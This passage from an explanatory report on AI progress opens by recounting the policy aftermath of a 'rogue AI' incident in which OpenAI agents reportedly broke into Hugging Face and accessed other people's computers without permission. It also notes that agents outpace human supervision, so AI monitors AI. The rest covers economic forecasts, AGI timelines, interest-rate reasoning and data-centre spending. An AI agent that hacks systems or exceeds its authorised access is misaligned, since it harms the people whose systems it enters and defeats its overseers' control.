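The break-in at Hugging Face fits their reply less well. Defences can improve, and OpenAI announced steps to strengthen its security. But Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that in many cases agents do too much, too fast, for humans to supervise in detail, so companies use AI to watch AI. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). Altman had declined an invitation to testify, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI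 in California, seeking an order barring its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Within weeks of the break-in, two representatives in Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to build "kill switches" into their systems. Another pair followed with a bill on security standards for agents, which Sabin (2026) described in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed making companies liable when their agents hack someone. The FRONTIER Act would go further and let the government suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But its sponsor introduced it in June, before the break-in, so the incident can explain only some of its support.

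Binding rules have come much more slowly. Eleven AI bills had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The agreement AI companies signed with President Trump later that month is voluntary. After the November elections, House members from both parties formed a group to investigate AI incidents and advise Congress on its response (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In December there was still no clear consensus on what a law should contain (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

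By then, nearly five months had passed since the break-in. That is fast for Congress, but if time horizons double every four months, the length of task that leading models could complete had more than doubled. The new Congress may still pass the FRONTIER Act. If it does, a model with no customers will have helped change the rules for an entire industry. If it passes nothing, adaptation will depend mostly on companies' own precautions, which failed in July.

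## Expert forecasts and market prices

Most surveys about AI ask either when it will reach some level of ability or how it will affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked the same people about both. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents gave the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then forecast economic growth and employment, both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

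In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI, and it can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home faster than most people.

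An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more. The rapid scenario therefore requires more than most definitions of AGI, which leave out physical work. The table gives average probabilities and median growth forecasts.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth 2025–29, overall | Growth 2025–29, if rapid | Growth 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
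| AI specialists | 38% | 46% | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

All four groups think AI is more likely than not to advance at least moderately, but none expects anything close to explosive growth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, growth of 3.5% would still be impressive, since the last ten-year period in which the US economy grew faster than that was 1992 to 2001.

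The employment forecasts are more dramatic. In the rapid scenario, economists expect 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now. They expect 59% if progress is slow, and Karger and colleagues attribute the difference between the two scenarios, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

### Why even rapid progress yields modest growth

Economists most often attributed their low growth forecasts to slow and uneven diffusion, and many mentioned electricity, cars and personal computers as earlier examples. They also expected an ageing population, less immigration, trade wars and shortages of chips and electricity to offset some of the gains. A few thought rapid progress could reduce GDP by causing unrest or a catastrophe. Even if progress has been rapid, superforecasters expect people to use generative AI in only 33% of their working hours in 2050, while economists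 expect 62%.

The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are of little use for judging the effects of such capable AI, because that period ends a year before the scenario's date. Those for 2045 to 2049 are more useful, but Karger and colleagues did not ask about growth between 2030 and 2044. Someone who expected an enormous boom in the 2030s, followed by ordinary growth, could have given the same answers. Most of the economists probably did not expect this, because their median forecast for the typical household's yearly income in 2050 is $100,000 in the rapid scenario, only 24% more than in 2023.

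The economists' forecasts imply that the American economy would be about 40% larger in 2050 with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, if growth moves steadily from its first forecast value to its second. In the earlier weak-link model, with an elasticity of 0.5 and other inputs fixed, output rises by that much if AI makes 29% of tasks free. So the economists are assuming that a technology that can do most cognitive and physical work would, after 20 years, have about the same effect as one that had fully automated less than a third of that work. Strict regulation or very slow adoption could produce this result, but it is a strong assumption.

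Some respondents may not have fully imagined the scenario. Economists expect office and analytical jobs to keep roughly their present share of the labour force in 2050, although AI in this scenario can do many of those jobs better than anyone. The forecasting page also displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept forecasts close to past rates. They also asked respondents to check any growth forecast above 30% for typing errors, though respondents could keep the forecast.

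The forecasts behind these medians are also very uncertain. For 2045 to 2049, economists' typical 80% range in the rapid scenario is 1% to 7%. A quarter of the AI specialists made a central forecast of 10% or more.

Karger and colleagues used these ranges to examine a claim by the economist Tom Cunningham that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. They divided the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 into parts:

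| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Disagreement linked to the probability of rapid progress | 0.3% |

They conclude that economists disagree far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. But their calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists who agree about the effects of each but disagree about which is more likely will appear to disagree about the economic effects. The result is still good evidence that much of the economic dispute would remain even if economists agreed about AI progress.

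In February 2026, a shorter version of the survey went to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the median in the main survey, but made similar growth forecasts. The two groups consisted of different people, so the higher probability may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

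Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) reach a much higher figure in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth rises to 15% a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they come from a company that sells AI. The extreme scenario assumes that AI does the work, while the rapid scenario assumes only that it could. Much of the gap between 15% and 3.3% is therefore probably a disagreement about how quickly AI will be adopted.

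### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2028 to the next century, largely because they refer to different milestones. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues give the median answer as 2047. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has separate questions about "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI system. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The criteria for general AI include passing a harder Turing test and assembling a complicated model car.

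| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | the "weakly general" tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | the "general" tests, including the model car | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
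| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | the same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The AI researchers' answers about tasks and about occupations are 69 years apart, which is hard to defend because an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that automating every occupation requires AI to be deployed as well as capable. But AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. The gap therefore seems to come more from the wording of the question than from anything the researchers knew about AI.

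The LEAP forecast also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. On that assumption, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Their median probability that it arrives before 2100 is 80%. Multiplying by that gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s instead of 2050. This is approximate, because multiplying the group's median answers can give a different result from multiplying each expert's answers and then taking the median.

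The same panel's median expert gave a 20% chance that the rapid scenario would best describe AI in 2030. It is odd to rate this scenario as likely by 2030 as AGI is by 2039, since the scenario seems harder to achieve. One explanation is that the rapid scenario only has to describe AI better than the other two scenarios do.

The question also asked respondents to predict other people's opinions. They gave the chance that a future panel would choose each scenario more often than the others. An earlier version of the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. If everyone expects 20% of the panel to choose rapid progress, the chance that it will be the most common choice may be close to zero. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its LEAP report after critics found an error involving this framing. The probabilities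 for the three scenarios therefore deserve less weight than their precision suggests.

People who work on AI forecasting full time generally expect AGI earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that AI company leaders in January 2025 put a 25% chance on AGI by 2026, without defining it clearly. They could claim success under Brockman's loose definition, but Hassabis would say AGI has not arrived. AI 2027 gave roughly a 25% chance that superhuman coders, meaning AI systems that program better than the best people, would arrive in 2027. This is a narrower target than AGI, though the forecasters expected such systems to speed up AI research.

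FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracks how individual forecasts change. As an approximate common definition, it takes AGI to be AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that during 2025 three members of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their forecast dates for AGI later. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic.

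### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of AGI in 2050 can't be checked yet, but some forecasts of intermediate steps can. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, by the end of 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks. The Olympiad result alone wouldn't prove that they were bad forecasters, since events with a 2% chance do happen.

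The institute's 2026 panel may have repeated the mistake. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters expected 2028 and the public 2037. Naam put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours in March 2026, one doubling short of that target. On the earlier trends, models would have reached it by July or October. METR's measurements are less certain for long tasks, but they would have to be very wrong for 2030 to be a good central forecast.

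AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If forecasters were making full use of what they knew, they should be unable to predict the direction of their next revision. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that they were reacting too slowly.

AI 2027 erred in the opposite direction. Its writers graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario assumed. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted superhuman coders in March 2027. At 65% of the assumed pace, they would arrive in March 2028, after 35 months instead of 23. That would be a modest error for a forecast that many people considered absurd, though this estimate assumes that the remaining steps are no harder than the early ones.

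Forecasts of economic effects have done worse when they predicted sudden change. Altman's expectation of large white-collar job losses by 2026 is the clearest example here. This record partly supports forecasters who expect fast AI progress but slow economic change. But the record is short, and the systems involved could not do whole jobs. 80,000 Hours warns that skill at forecasting near-term events may not carry over to distant and radically new ones.

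### What interest rates imply about AGI

Investors have money at stake, so their trades may reveal expectations that surveys miss. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish first made this argument in 2023, focusing on real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them then, and people who expect to be dead by then have even less reason. If many people thought either outcome likely, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise today.

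Economists express this with the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \delta + \theta g$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

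Few investors are certain about AGI, so one has to average over what might happen. Suppose there is a chance *p* that growth jumps from 2% to 30% a year after five years and stays there. A bond that pays one dollar in *T* years then has a price today of

$$P_T = (1-p)\,P_T^{\text{normal}} + p\,P_T^{\text{boom}}, \qquad \text{yield} = -\frac{\ln P_T}{T}$$

In the boom, people are so rich that they hardly value the extra dollar, so almost all of the bond's value comes from the normal case. With the same values for *ρ* and *θ*, the yields are:

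| Chance of the boom | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 17% | 26% |

A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years would raise the 30-year yield by about 0.7 percentage points, almost exactly as much as a 20% chance of the boom would.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first wrote, 30-year real rates in the United States were around 1.5%. They concluded that investors saw no high probability of AI causing explosive growth or extinction within a few decades. They also found that real rates tend to be higher in countries where forecasters expect faster growth, which supports the idea that expected growth raises rates. American real rates later rose by about a percentage point, but heavy government borrowing could explain the rise as easily as AI could.

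Their argument is about AI with extreme effects, so it mostly doesn't apply to AGI with small effects. If investors agree with the economists in the Karger survey that there is a 14% chance of rapid progress, which would raise growth by about one percentage point, the Ramsey rule implies that interest rates should rise by only about 0.14 points. A rise that small would be impossible to distinguish from movements with other causes. Low interest rates are therefore evidence against AGI that arrives early and has enormous effects, but they are compatible with AGI arriving next year if it changes the economy as little as Altman said in 2024.

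One objection is that bond traders may not have thought about AGI. Chow and his co-authors reply that anyone who has can profit by betting on higher rates, and that the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, long before AGI arrives. But such a trader might have to bear years of losses first, and the few people who are confident about AGI may not have enough money to move the government bond market.

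Interest rates could also stay low for reasons within the theory. A worker who expects AI to take her job has reason to save more, even if the economy as a whole gets richer. Uncertainty encourages saving too. With uncertain growth and no extinction risk, the rule becomes

$$r = \rho + \theta\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2\sigma^2$$

where *μ* is average growth and *σ* measures how widely it might vary. If *θ* is 2 and *σ* rises from 2% to 10%, the interest rate falls by 1.9 points, enough to cancel the effect of almost one extra point of average growth. Money might also become more useful in a world with AGI, for example if it could buy decades of healthy life. People would then want to save for that future even if they expected to be rich.

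Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested whether bond investors react to news about AI by looking at US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields should have risen if the releases had made investors think explosive growth or extinction was more likely. On average, yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, with the largest moves in longer-term bonds. In their model, this means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes had become less likely. Greater uncertainty did not appear to explain the fall.

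Yields can fall after a release even when investors still take an AI boom seriously, because prices already include what people expected of the model and respond only to the surprise. If an underwhelming release cut the perceived chance of the boom from 20% to 15%, the 30-year yield in the example above would fall by 0.2 points. The sample is also small, and other economic news arrives in the same weeks. All the releases came before models could work for hours on their own, so the result is weak evidence about what investors believe now.

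### Data-centre spending as a bet

Technology companies are betting far more visibly on AI than bond investors are. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres. That is over 60% more than the estimate of $448 billion that Karger and colleagues cite for 2025, which also includes Oracle. Sarma and colleagues count such investment among the more informative inputs to AI forecasts, because the people making it stand to lose money.

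A rough calculation gives the revenue that would justify the spending. To recover an investment *K* over *n* years with a yearly return *i*, a company needs a yearly surplus, after running costs, of

$$\text{surplus} = K \times \frac{i}{1-(1+i)^{-n}}$$

Suppose 60% of the $725 billion pays for chips and other equipment that last five years, and the rest for buildings and power supplies that last twenty. At a return of 10%, the equipment has to earn $115 billion a year and the buildings $34 billion. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue, the companies need about $250 billion of additional revenue a year from the 2026 investment alone.

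If the companies investing in data centres spend the same amount every year for five years, the required revenue reaches about $1.2 trillion a year. The latest revenue run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI total at most about $150 billion, an eighth of that. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the investing companies also use data centres for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, and sell their own AI products. Even if a third of the investment had nothing to do with AI, the rest would need to earn about $800 billion a year.

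That revenue is an average over possible outcomes, so we can't tell from the spending how likely the companies think AGI is. Suppose they see an 80% chance that the 2026 investment brings in only $125 billion a year, half of what it needs to break even, and a 20% chance that it brings in $750 billion. The average is $250 billion, which is enough to break even. A company that is almost sure of moderate success could sensibly invest the same amount as one that expects to fail but sees a small chance of enormous revenue.

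Companies may also be spending partly to protect existing revenue rather than to create more. If a rival's AI could take away a search business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, building data centres can be worthwhile even at a poor return. Investors in the 1990s similarly paid for far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. They were right that the internet would become important, but many lost their money.

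The bet does require AI to become a very large industry. Revenue of $1.2 trillion is about 4% of American GDP in 2025, or around 8% of what American workers earn in a year, though the customers would be all over the world. AI could earn that much by helping people with part of their work, without replacing most of them. If the companies were confident that AGI would soon be able to do most office jobs, it would be worth spending much more, but they might not be able to, because chip factories and power stations take years to build.
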